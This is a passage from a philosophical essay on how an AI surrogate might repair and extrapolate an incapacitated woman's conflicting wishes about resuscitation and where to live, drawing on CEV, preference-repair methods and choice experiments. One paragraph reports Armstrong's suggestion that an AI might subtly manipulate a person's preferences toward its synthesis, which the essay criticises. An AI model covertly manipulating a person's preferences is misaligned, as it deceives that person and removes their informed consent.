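Another view gives the actual person more control, because no ideal self automatically has authority over her. Suppose someone who cares about the environment could become a marine biologist, a conservationist or a banker who invests in green technology. In each case, a fully informed and consistent version of her would endorse that life. On this view, she should imagine seeing all three ideal selves, ask which she would choose to be, and do what that self would want her to do.

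The chosen self acts as a trustee who looks after her interests but doesn't have to follow her present preferences. Letting her choose may seem to give the final say to the person whose ignorance made idealization necessary. Defenders can answer that she chooses only among selves who are already well informed and consistent, so whichever she chooses won't share her factual mistakes. They also point out that people already make similar choices. Someone might turn down a high-powered job, for example, because they don't want to become the kind of person who succeeds in it.

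The view works only if the actual person would make a definite choice. Its defenders accept that if this choice were also indeterminate, the original problem would remain. Suppose the woman could see one ideal self who had learned to accept care and wanted resuscitation, and another who had made peace with death. She might recognize herself in one of them at once, and the AI would learn something new about her. Seeing how a decision fits into a whole outlook could help her choose where weighing the two outcomes hadn't. But if she loved something in each self, she would be as torn between them as she was between her original wishes. She could try to choose which self should decide for her, but the same problem could arise again.

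Shemmer offers a way to rule out some of the candidates. In his example, someone's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and then wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer proposes that the informed self may give only advice that could in principle be justified to the actual person, at least through someone they have good reason to trust. This test would protect the woman from advice that makes sense only to a convert, but it wouldn't exclude either of her ideal selves. One could explain its advice by her love for her grandchildren and the other by her love for her daughter, and she would understand both explanations.

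### Should consistency or knowledge come first?

An AI might make someone's preferences consistent before extrapolating them, or extrapolate first and deal with any remaining inconsistency afterwards. Armstrong raises this question for humankind in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*. He notes that a Marxist and a libertarian may treat the people around them similarly, but with complete power to redesign the universe, each might create something the other would find hellish. He argues that agreement becomes harder to find the further the AI extrapolates people, so it should find a coherent volition first and then extrapolate that.

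Something similar could happen within one person. The woman may manage her two loves well enough in daily life and find them irreconcilable only when the AI asks what an ideal life would be. Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that extrapolation would mostly leave out such abstract thinking, except where it would apply in particular situations that people live through. He admitted that he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly when he wrote the proposal, and was still unsure how to balance what people say they want against their urges.

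The order can change the answer even in a small example. Suppose again that the woman prefers home to her daughter's house, her daughter's house to a nursing home, and the nursing home to home. But she prefers her daughter's house to the nursing home only because she wrongly believes the nursing home bans evening visits, and she would prefer the nursing home if she knew the truth. Suppose also that the AI breaks circles by reversing the weakest preference, which here is her preference for the nursing home over home.

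| Order | What happens | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | Correcting her belief removes the circle, and the AI has nothing left to repair | Nursing home, home, daughter's house |
| Consistency first | The AI puts home above the nursing home, then corrects her belief about visits | Home, nursing home, daughter's house |

The only problem with her original preferences was a false belief about visiting hours. The AI that starts by making those preferences consistent sends her home, overruling a preference she would have kept. When a conflict may rest on a factual mistake, correcting the mistake first seems clearly better.

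The opposite order is arguably better for another kind of inconsistency. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so their preferences can depend on where they start. Suppose the woman's home scores 7 for independence and 3 for company, her daughter's house scores 4 and 7, and losses count double. If she starts at home, moving would gain her 4 points of company but lose her 3 of independence, which feel like 6, so she stays. If she starts at her daughter's house, going home would gain her 3 points of independence but lose her 4 of company, which feel like 8, so she stays there too.

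If the AI simulates her reflecting for years before it deals with this inconsistency, its answer may depend on where she lives in the simulation. If it replaces her gains and losses with totals before simulating her reflection, her daughter's house scores higher, 11 to 10, wherever she starts. Yudkowsky has suggested roughly this second order, because an AI aiming for a consistent set of values eventually has to convert such reactions into judgments about outcomes anyway.

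Yudkowsky would then give the repaired version of the person an accurate model of the actual person, so that it could still predict how she would feel. For example, if the woman would go on missing her home badly enough to lose 2 points, her daughter's house would fall to 9 and home would score higher. He thinks this could also answer Sobel's worry about an adviser who thinks the actual person would be better off dead. The repaired version would no longer see her ordinary life as a terrible loss compared with its own.

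This procedure assumes that the extra weight a person gives to losses is a distortion, except for the feelings it causes. That may be reasonable when the woman is choosing where to live. It would be harder to defend if she thought she owed more to what she already had, such as her home or existing relationships, than to equally good things she might gain.

Making her consistent first is riskiest when the conflict is between two things she loves. If the AI applied a rule that favoured her wish to live, and only then extrapolated her wishes, the informed version of her might want resuscitation without hesitation. The AI could truthfully report that its model of her showed no conflict, but it would not have tested whether knowledge and reflection would remove the woman's own conflict.

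## Formal methods for repairing inconsistent preferences

Preference repair turns inconsistent preferences into consistent ones by a stated rule. An AI needs such a rule whether it makes the woman's preferences consistent before extrapolating her wishes or finds afterwards that her wishes still form a cycle. Economists and computer scientists have developed several such rules, mostly for data on purchases, film ratings and database searches, where little depends on any one answer.

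Suppose the woman's preferences about where to live are still circular, and the AI can now tell how strong each one is. She prefers her own home (A) to her daughter's house (B) by 3, her daughter's house to a nursing home (C) by 2, and the nursing home to her own home by 1.

### Changing as little as possible

The AI could keep as many of her preferences as possible and give up the one she holds least strongly. If it drops her preference for C over A, the other two imply the ranking A, B, C. There are six possible rankings, and each overrides something:

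| Ranking | Preferences it overrides | Total strength overridden |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 3 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 3 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 4 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 5 |

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, apply a similar idea to what people choose instead of how strongly they feel. For each candidate ranking, their method goes through the person's choices and counts the available options that the ranking places above the one the person took. It weights each count by how often the person made that choice, adds up the results, and picks the ranking with the lowest total. They call this lowest total the swaps index:

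swaps index = the minimum, over all rankings P, of Σ f(M, x) × (number of options in M that P places above x)

Here f(M, x) is the share of all the person's choices in which they faced the set of options M and took x. Suppose the AI has watched the woman choose A over B three times, B over C twice and C over A once. The best ranking is again A, B, C, which conflicts with one of the six choices, so the index is 1/6, or about 17 percent.

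The index also measures how bad a lapse is. If someone ranks five nursing homes, picking the second-best adds one swap and picking the worst adds four. An older method by Houtman and Maks, which discards the fewest choices needed to make the rest consistent, treats both lapses alike.

When an AI decides which questions to ask, counting choices means it can change the best ranking by repeating a question. If it offered the woman C or A ten more times and she chose C each time, 11 choices would support her preference for C over A. The best ranking would become C, A, B, although she had revealed nothing new.

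Strength may also be the wrong reason to keep a preference. The woman might feel only a slight pull towards the nursing home and still think she ought to prefer it, because her daughter would worry if she lived alone. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, study cases like this using methods from the theory of how people should revise their beliefs. In their example, someone ranks three items 1, 2, 3, from best to worst, and then has to accept, on some authority, that 3 is better than 1. Keeping the whole original ranking would create a circle, so the person has to give up part of it. If the comparison of 1 with 2 matters more, the new ranking is 3, 1, 2. If the comparison of 2 with 3 matters more, it is 2, 3, 1. If they matter equally, the person gives up both and keeps only the preference for 3 over 1.

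For the woman, this would mean keeping her preference for C over A because she endorses it. If the AI then kept the stronger of her other two preferences, it would rank the places C, A, B and send her to the nursing home, which came last when the AI dropped her weakest preference. Haret and Wallner connect their model to Frankfurt's second-order volitions and to the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that people can rank their own preferences. They try to show only how to make the choice coherently, not which preference a person should keep. The AI would still have to find out how she ranks her preferences, and she could be divided about that too.

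Sometimes a person wants to withdraw a preference without replacing it. Suppose the woman ranks four places in the order home, daughter's house, sheltered flat, nursing home, and then says that home isn't better than the nursing home after all. The AI can't delete only that comparison, because the rest of her ranking still implies it. Mindolin and Chomicki (2009), in *Contracting preference relations for database applications*, show that a ranking of this form has four minimal repairs. A repair is minimal if restoring any of the other comparisons it deletes would make the ranking imply the withdrawn preference again. One repair deletes every comparison that places home above another option, a second deletes every comparison that places an option above the nursing home, and the remaining two delete a mixture.

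So "change as little as possible" can allow several answers. Mindolin and Chomicki would have the system propose one repair and show the user its effects. The user could then undo it or name preferences that the next attempt must protect. That works well for their example, someone shopping for a car. But the woman who has had a severe stroke couldn't take part, so the AI would have to pick one of the four itself.

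### Separating the circular part

A different method looks for a score for each option, so that the differences between scores come as close as possible to the strengths of the person's preferences. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed this method, known as HodgeRank, for large and incomplete sets of ratings. For the woman, it chooses the scores a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared errors:

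(a − b − 3)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 1)²

No scores fit perfectly. The differences a − b, b − c and c − a always add up to 0, while her strengths add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The best fit spreads this excess of 6 evenly, so that each preference has a circular part of 2, and what remains is consistent:

| Preference | Strength | Consistent part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
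| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

With the scores set to average zero, home (A) still comes first with 2/3, while the daughter's house (B) and the nursing home (C) tie at −1/3. They tie even though the woman prefers B to C by 2, because she strongly prefers A to B but slightly prefers C to A. If her preference for C over A rose from 1 to 1.5, C would score higher than B, but dropping the weakest link would still give the order A, B, C.

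The method also shows how much of her preferences the scores don't capture. The squares of the strengths add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The squares of the circular parts add up to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so 86 percent of the total is circular. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of information a "certificate of reliability". A small circular share means the ranking represents the data well, and a large one means the data have no reasonable overall ranking. They add that circles aren't necessarily errors and may be inherent in what the person prefers.

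Preference repair returns an answer however large the conflict is, and without the certificate, the AI couldn't tell from that answer how large the conflict was. Suppose the woman's three preferences had strengths of 301, 300 and 299. Least squares would again give scores of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, and dropping the weakest link would again give A, B, C, but more than 99.99 percent of the total would now be circular.

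An AI could therefore use the remainder, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure muddle. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay provides no such measure. A high value could weaken the AI's justification for acting on the repaired ranking. Under the invented formula used earlier to illustrate Yudkowsky's discount, a muddle of 0.86 would leave a "no" with about 14 percent of its strength and a "yes" with about 2 percent.

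Someone would have to justify this choice of measure, however. The swaps index put the woman's inconsistency at 17 percent when the AI treated the same numbers as counts of choices. Her preferences are mildly inconsistent when measured by how much a ranking must override, but severely inconsistent when measured by how well any set of scores can fit them. An AI that held back whenever inconsistency exceeded 50 percent would therefore act if it used the swaps index and hold back if it used the other measure.

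The remainder can also be zero when there is a conflict. With only two options there is only one comparison, which two scores can always match exactly, so if the AI entered the woman's preference about resuscitation as a single number, the remainder would be zero however torn she was. The same can happen when a comparison is missing. If she preferred A to B by 3 and A to C by 1 but had no view on B against C, the scores would put C above B by 2, again with no remainder. That is a sensible guess if nobody has asked her to compare B and C, but not if she has thought about it and can't rank them.

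When the method finds circular preferences, it can help show which options they involve. Jiang and colleagues give the example of food lovers who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The circles occur only among options of similar rank, so the ranking of the two groups is reliable even though the ranking within each group isn't. The woman might likewise have circular preferences among three nursing homes and still prefer all three to staying in hospital. An AI could then arrange her discharge without settling which home is best, which is close to Yudkowsky's advice to act only on the coherent parts of a person's volition.

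### Weighing and adding a person's concerns

In a 2019 research agenda, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed building one utility function for a person out of the many small preferences in their head. He calls these partial preferences, and each compares two situations that differ in one respect. For example, a person might prefer being rich to being poor, or prefer to avoid a dark alley for fear of a mugging.

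The AI would first identify these preferences in the person's own thinking. If the person had never considered an issue, the AI would estimate how they would answer a brief hypothetical question about it, because long questioning can create new preferences. It would weight each preference by its intensity, and give less weight to preferences about situations far from ordinary experience. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to cover every possible situation, put them on a common scale and add them up.

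Preferences about preferences change the weights of other preferences. If someone wishes they were more generous, the AI gives more weight to their generous preferences. But a faint wish doesn't override a strong attachment. In Frankfurt's example, a father is horrified by his urge to kill his son. His horror would greatly reduce the weight of that urge but might not eliminate it, whereas Frankfurt would give the urge no weight.

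Here is how the addition might go for the woman in hospital, with invented numbers and a third option in which the doctors treat her for two weeks and then review whether to continue:

| Option | Time with her grandchildren | Sparing her daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation and full treatment | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Resuscitation and a two-week trial | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| No resuscitation | 0 | 4 | 4 |

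The trial wins because it preserves most of what she wants on both sides. Armstrong thinks such cases are normal because two preferences are very rarely completely opposed. He thinks some compromise is almost always available and will emerge from the weighted sum. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies who could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

Adding the scores doesn't automatically favour a compromise, though. If the trial scored only 2.5 and 2, halfway between the extremes, its total would be 4.5 and the AI would choose full treatment. A compromise has to preserve more than a proportional share of each good, and whether one exists depends on the person's circumstances. If the woman found even a day on a ventilator unacceptable, the AI would have only 5 and 4 to compare, and it would choose full treatment, just as it would if the totals were 5 and 4.99.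 A wish to put her daughter first might raise the 4 to 6 and reverse the decision.

Armstrong accepts that human preferences are far from a utility function, but he wants to build one from them because utility functions tend to stay the same when an agent can modify itself, while other kinds of preferences may not. He expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and he would rather start from a stable synthesis than let unstable preferences drift until they settle. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another. These are good reasons for a designer whose AI will shape the distant future, but weak ones for a surrogate that has to make one decision about resuscitation. They also don't show that the woman herself would want her preferences made consistent.

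Armstrong doesn't know how his plan should handle all preferences that apply to themselves, such as "give less weight to simple principles," which is itself a simple principle. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that people are unreliable guides to how an AI should combine their preferences, and often say things about this that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out. The woman might sincerely say that family should always come first, without having thought about what that would mean for all her other decisions.

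Armstrong also expects that people told by an AI "this is what you really prefer" will probably say no, simply because a machine is telling them. He suggests involving the person in building the synthesis, and thinks their other preferences should stop the AI from forcibly rewriting them. But he says that if designers were confident the synthesis was safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate the human's preferences towards it". A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the synthesis instead, and warned that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less.

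Quietly steering the woman into agreement would also make her acceptance useless as evidence that the AI had understood her. If she instead looked at the AI's synthesis and freely accepted it, her acceptance would be some evidence of that, and might give the AI a warrant to act.

### Arrow's theorem within one person

Addition requires the AI to compare the strengths of very different concerns. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that shows what happens without such comparisons, and it applies equally to the criteria that one person uses. Suppose each criterion only puts the options in order. If there are three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of these orders into a complete and transitive overall ranking while meeting three conditions:

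- If every criterion places one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of any two options depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion decides every comparison regardless of the others.

Comparing each pair of places by counting the considerations that favor each one meets all three conditions, but it produced a cycle in the woman's preferences. She could rank the places by independence alone, but that breaks the last condition. Least squares breaks the second condition, because the tie between the daughter's house and the nursing home depended partly on how each compared with home.

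The theorem no longer applies if the considerations supply comparable amounts as well as orders. The scores below put the places in the same orders that produced the cycle:

| | Independence | Company | Sparing her daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Daughter's house | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Nursing home | 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 |

The totals rank the places without a cycle, the order of any two places depends only on their own scores, and no single consideration overrides the others. But the ranking depends on the scale used for each consideration. If company counted four times as much, the totals would be 31, 32 and 28, and the AI would send her to her daughter's house.

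So the AI needs some evidence of how she trades one good against another. She may have given some already, for example by turning down a larger flat because it was too far from her friends. Such evidence is probably easier to find within one life than between two people, because one person makes these trades regularly. But it is missing where help is most needed, as with Sartre's student, who can't weigh his mother's happiness against fighting in the war. Comparable weights therefore get around Arrow's theorem when a person has many concerns and knows roughly how they compare, but they don't help with options the person can't rank, unless the AI supplies weights of its own.

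### Is the repaired preference still hers?

Economists face a similar problem when they use people's choices to judge which policies are good for those people. Many treat departures from the standard theory of rational choice as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this practice for treating a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, a model they find psychologically and philosophically problematic.

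If they are right, an AI shouldn't assume that behind the woman's circular preferences is a self who ranks the places A, B, C. Her three preferences may be all there is, in which case it would be a mistake to call the repaired ranking her "true" preference.

Apesteguia and Ballester show that their method recovers a person's true ranking in a wide range of models in which people have one but sometimes choose wrongly. Lu and Netzer extend the result to shoppers choosing quantities of goods, under a condition that only some models of choice satisfy. These results are useful if the woman has a stable ranking and occasionally slips, but they can't show that she has one, because the models assume it.

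Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends reconstructing a person's preferences without assuming an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and argues that structural rationality is enough to make sense of this reconstruction. On this approach, the woman's preferences fall short of a standard of consistency even if no part of her meets it.

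That answers the objection about psychology, but she could meet the standard by reversing any one of her three preferences. Even if she ought to adopt one of the resulting rankings, it doesn't follow that one of them already measures what is good for her. The AI would need some further reason to choose among the three rankings, such as how strong each preference is or which preferences she thinks matter most.

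Armstrong's plan is less vulnerable to the objection about inner agents, because he says openly that he is constructing a utility function, not discovering one. But he then can't justify acting on it by saying that the person wanted it all along. He would have to appeal to the quality of the construction or to the person's willingness to accept it.

An AI could also leave some comparisons unrepaired. In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the woman sometimes chose resuscitation and sometimes refused it, though nothing relevant had changed, the rule would rank neither above the other. Apesteguia and Ballester compare this rule with their own.

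The AI would also need to know which she would choose if all three homes were on offer, because without that choice the rule reproduces the circle. Suppose she would choose her own home. She would then have chosen home once when the nursing home was available, and the nursing home once when home was available, so those two are unranked. Home still ranks above her daughter's house, and her daughter's house above the nursing home. Nothing ranks above home, so the AI has a case for sending her there without overruling her preference for the nursing home when those are the only two options.

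Bernheim and Rangel's rule is strict about contradictions but can rank options on very little evidence. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example, shown here with simple numbers. In 90 percent of a person's choices, they take x over y or y over z. In another 5 percent they take y from all three, and in the last 5 percent they take z over x. The swaps index supports the ranking x, y, z. Bernheim and Rangel's rule places z above x, because the person never took x on the few occasions when z was also available. Conversely, one careless choice among a thousand can leave two options unranked. An AI that used the rule would have to decide which choices to ignore as slips, which reintroduces some of the judgment the rule was meant to avoid.

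### What people do when they see the inconsistency

Whether people would accept a repair is partly an empirical question. People do give circular answers. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first partner was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

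Each of those choices favours the partner who is better in two of three respects, so the students may have been counting considerations, as the woman did with her three places. May argued that utility theory can't represent many people's preferences even approximately, but the other 45 students gave consistent answers, and some of the 17 circles may have been random mistakes. The 17 students might also have changed their answers if someone had pointed out the circle.

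In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people the chance to reconsider. They recruited 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, and first asked which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Six were standard rules of rational choice, including transitivity, and six were deliberately unappealing reversals. Reversed transitivity, for example, says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer C to A. If a participant endorsed a rule, the experimenters might use it to make a choice that determined the participant's pay.

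Participants endorsed the standard rules about 85 percent of the time and the reversed ones about 10 percent of the time. They then made 33 choices among lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules, and endorsing a rule didn't make them any less likely to break it. Of those who endorsed transitivity, 43 percent broke it at least once. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their own choices. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The figures below are percentages of the conflicts in each row:

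| Rule endorsed and broken | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All standard rules (468 conflicts) | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Transitivity (41) | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| All reversed rules (124) | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Reversed transitivity (22) | 0 | 50 | 23 | 27 |

When people who wanted to be transitive saw that they hadn't been, they usually changed their choices and hardly ever abandoned the rule. The reversed rules suggest that they weren't just trying to please the experimenters. This is the best evidence that someone with a cycle might welcome a repair. But the participants decided for themselves which choice to change. The results don't show that they would have accepted a formula's decision, or that they gave up the preference they held least strongly.

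Participants left more than a third of their conflicts with standard rules unresolved. Some may have been tired. They left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, where participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, the figure rose from 33 to 65 percent, which is much harder to attribute to chance. An AI therefore can't assume that someone who leaves an inconsistency in place has considered it and decided to keep it.

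Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule, accounting for the many choices each participant had made. They found clear evidence for only two rules that people corrected their choices more often for the standard rule than for its reversal. These were transitivity and the rule that an option chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the others is removed. They then tested the second rule on 451 people online. Participants who had endorsed and broken it corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for its reversal. The effect is real, but most violations remained, even for one of the two rules people seem readiest to follow.

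Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules because they can see what went wrong. They also point out that in two of the three transitivity problems, one lottery was clearly better than the others, so participants who broke the rule were probably not paying attention. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked Cornell University students about hypothetical retirement investments and let them reconsider their inconsistent choices. They found that the 596 students' revised choices were, on average, more consistent with almost all the rules.

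These participants chose between small gambles or between hypothetical pensions, so they gave up little by correcting a mistake. The woman would probably correct her circular preferences just as readily if they came from misreading a brochure about the nursing home. But if they came from caring about her independence, her companionship and her daughter, correcting them would mean giving one of these less weight, which no participant in these experiments was asked to do.

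## The argument for holding back, premise by premise

If making the woman's wishes consistent would require giving less weight to something she loves, perhaps an AI shouldn't do that for her. The strongest argument for holding back has four premises. It combines Yudkowsky's remark about acting only on the coherent parts of a person's volition with Frankfurt's view of ambivalence, though neither of them put it this way.

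1. An AI's warrant to act for a person comes from what that person would want on reflection.
2. Where the person would still be divided on reflection, there is no one thing they want.
3. Without some one thing that the person wants, the AI has no warrant to act.
4. Without a warrant, the AI should leave things as they are.

The AI should therefore give the woman's doctors no instruction about resuscitation. Unlike the halting rule in the 2004 essay, this argument applies even if the AI has understood her perfectly. Anyone who thinks the AI should do more has to reject at least one premise.

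### Warrant without a wish

If you find a stranger unconscious in the road, you call an ambulance without first working out what the stranger would want after years of reflection. The emergency and the stranger's interest in staying alive seem to justify calling. An AI might have the same kind of justification for acting when the woman's heart stops.

A defender of the argument can reply that you call the ambulance because nearly everyone would want you to, so your justification still comes from a guess about the stranger's wishes. If the stranger wore a bracelet refusing treatment, you would have to reconsider. But the bracelet shows only that a clear refusal can cancel a justification based on someone's welfare, and the woman hasn't clearly refused. If concern for her survival justified treatment before the AI looked at her wishes, it's hard to see why finding a conflict among them should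 remove that justification.

The defender has a better reply where the woman's good depends on what she cares about. An AI can tell that pain is bad for her without settling her conflict. It can't tell so easily whether two more years of dependence would be good for her, because that depends on how much she values time with her grandchildren compared with sparing her daughter. The claim that warrant always comes from reflective wishes is therefore too strong, but it may be nearly right for the question on which she is divided.

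### Divided on the whole, agreed on parts

If the woman is ambivalent, Frankfurt would say there is no truth about whether she really wants resuscitation. Narrower questions about what she wants can still have answers. Suppose the doctors could keep her on a ventilator for months, though she had no chance of waking. This would give her no time with her grandchildren and exhaust her daughter, so both her wishes count against it, and the AI can rule it out without choosing between them. A defender of holding back can accept this and apply the argument only to the remaining options.

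A divided person may also lean one way. In *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, Ventham and Coninx imagine Aoife, an academic who must move to Italy to advance her career but also wants to stay near her partner, family and friends. Drawing on Coates, they argue that she can take the job for good reasons while still identifying with her wish to stay. If Aoife can act on her leaning without becoming wholehearted, perhaps an AI can act on it for her.

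The defender could answer that Aoife is entitled to decide whether to act on her leaning, and that an AI that acted first would make that decision for her. This is fair if she only feels one desire more strongly, since people don't always want to act on their strongest desire. It is weaker if a fully informed Aoife would take the job and still feel drawn to what she gave up, like Swindell's engaged man, because the AI then knows what she would decide.

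### How much warrant is enough?

The argument also assumes that an AI either has a warrant or has none. But a slight reason to think someone wants something often justifies a small favour. If the woman seems to lean towards having music on, a nurse may turn on the radio, though an equally slight lean wouldn't justify selling her house. Warrant could therefore weaken gradually as a person's wishes become more divided, and an AI could need more of it when more is at stake.

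A defender might object that permission doesn't come in degrees, since a patient has either agreed to an operation or not. But even if warrant comes in degrees, there can be a sharp line between permitted and forbidden acts. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 1, that playing music requires a warrant of 0.2 and a decision about resuscitation requires 0.8. If the woman's divided wishes give the AI a warrant of 0.5 for either option on both questions, it may choose whether to play music, but it may not decide about resuscitation.

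So even if division only weakens the AI's warrant, the AI may still have to hold back from serious decisions. But this doesn't settle whether to attempt resuscitation, because neither attempting it nor withholding it reaches 0.8, and one of the two will happen.

### Inaction takes a side

In the banana case, if the AI shouldn't give you a banana because you would predictably complain, then it also shouldn't withhold one, since you would just as predictably complain about going without. The argument for holding back needs a reason why doing nothing requires no justification.

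The result of the AI doing nothing can also depend on facts unrelated to the person. Doctors at one hospital might attempt resuscitation unless someone tells them not to, while doctors at another attempt it only if someone asks. If the AI held back, the woman would be resuscitated in the first hospital and die in the second, although her wishes are the same in both.

The defender can reply that the doctors and the people who wrote each hospital's policy are responsible for these outcomes, and that an AI without a warrant should leave the matter to them. This is a good reply for an AI that nobody has asked to decide, but it is less convincing for an AI surrogate. The doctors consult the surrogate because they need someone to speak for the woman, and if it stays silent, people who know less about her will decide. The reply is weaker still if an AI runs the machines keeping her alive, because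 leaving things as they are then means continuing to treat her.

### Reversibility and urgency

Some of the caution that seems to come from a person's inner conflict may really come from the risk of a permanent mistake. To separate the two, suppose the woman has recovered somewhat and is evenly divided between staying at home and moving closer to her daughter. The AI can act now or wait a month, and it faces one of three choices:

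- It could sell her house, which would be permanent.
- It could arrange a trial month at her daughter's house and keep her own.
- It could buy her a flat near her daughter, which someone else will take on Friday if she doesn't, and for which she would have to sell her house.

Suppose that after a month she would firmly want either to stay or to move, and that each is equally likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a permanent mistake would do her 10 units of harm, a mistaken trial month 1 unit, and a month of waiting at home without enough help 2 units.

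| Choice | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the house | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 2 | Wait |
| Arrange a trial month | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 2 | Act |
| Buy the flat before Friday | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | Act |

She is equally divided in all three cases, but the AI should wait in only one. If she loses the flat, waiting can be as permanent a mistake as buying it, and she also goes a month without enough help.

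Her conflict still matters. If there were a 95 percent chance that she would want to move, the expected loss from selling the house would be only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the AI should sell it. Doctors likewise follow a competent patient's steady refusal of treatment even when the patient will die. An irreversible act can be justified when the person's wishes are clear, and a reversible act can still benefit a divided person. The case for caution is strongest when the person is divided and the act is irreversible.

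The calculation also assumes that the woman's wishes will settle within a month, which makes her conflict resemble spread. If her idealized self has already reflected for years and is still divided, another month won't help. Whatever the AI does will go against one of her wishes, and waiting will only add the harm of the delay. The AI might still have reason to wait because its model of her could be wrong, but that doesn't show that a correctly predicted conflict removes the AI's warrant.

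In the hospital, reversibility favours resuscitation, because doctors can stop treatment later but can't undo a death. In the imaginary hospital where doctors attempt resuscitation only on request, an AI guided by reversibility would request it, while an AI that held back would let the woman die. Requesting it seems better, which suggests that reversibility explains much of the appeal of holding back in ordinary hospitals.

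However, stopping treatment later is a real option only if someone has the authority to stop it. Suppose the AI asks for resuscitation because doctors can stop treatment later, but also believes that a divided person never gives it a warrant to act. If she survives and remains divided, the AI will have no warrant to ask the doctors to stop, and a choice it made because it was reversible could become permanent.

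### The best case for an asymmetry

The best reason to treat acting differently from not acting is that interfering with someone requires permission, while declining to help them usually doesn't. In *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, for example, Wijsbek and Nys (2022) hold that a doctor who refuses a patient's request to end her life doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, but a doctor who treats her against her will always does.

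On this view, if a woman is divided over selling her house, the AI may not sell it, because she hasn't given it permission. One objection is that keeping the house also frustrates one of her wishes. The reply is that this doesn't wrong her, because she had no right to have the AI sell it.

The asymmetry is weaker within one person than between two. Harming one person to benefit another is wrong partly because the person harmed gets nothing in return. If the AI trades some of the woman's independence for more of her daughter's company, she gets something in return for her loss. The remaining objection is her authority over her own life, which is a serious reason against selling her house but doesn't always favour inaction by the AI. Resuscitation interferes with her body, so if she hasn't permitted it, the same principle might require the AI to tell the doctors to stop.

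It also matters whether the AI has agreed to decide for her. Someone she has appointed to choose where she lives can fail her by doing nothing, whereas a passer-by is free to decline. The asymmetry is therefore most convincing when nobody has appointed the AI and it is considering a new and permanent interference in her life.

### The argument for resolving

The rival argument, also reconstructed here, begins from the fact that a person has only one life to live:

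1. When two of a person's wishes conflict, at most one of them can come fully true.
2. Delay and inaction also help to determine which one does.
3. An outcome that an AI chooses in the light of the person's own concerns is likely to serve them better than one that comes about by default.
4. The person may also wish to be consistent, or to be free of the conflict.

The AI should therefore resolve the conflict and act on the result.

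Something will happen to the woman whatever the AI does, but this doesn't show that the AI should choose the outcome. The argument for letting it choose depends mostly on the claim that it would choose better than the default. That is plausible if she leans one way, or if the AI can find a plan that gives her most of what she wants on both sides. If her wishes are evenly balanced and no such plan exists, the AI has no reason to expect its choice to serve her better than the hospital's usual practice.

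A wish to be consistent is a more promising justification, because the AI would be acting on something the woman wants. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants usually revised their circular choices once they saw them, but they were choosing for themselves among lotteries. The woman could sincerely want her conflict to end and still object if the AI ended it by dismissing her concern for her daughter.

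Ventham and Coninx also give a reason not to resolve a conflict too thoroughly. While Aoife wants both lives, she is more likely to notice facts about Italy and about home, and to imagine each life vividly. If she keeps caring about the option she turns down, she stays open to evidence that she should reconsider. She would lose that advantage if an AI removed one of her desires.

The rival argument is stronger if "resolving" means only choosing what to do while leaving both of her loves intact, as an agent could for Feldman and Hazlett's John. Such a choice would be enough to deal with her having only one life.

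### Ambivalence about suicide

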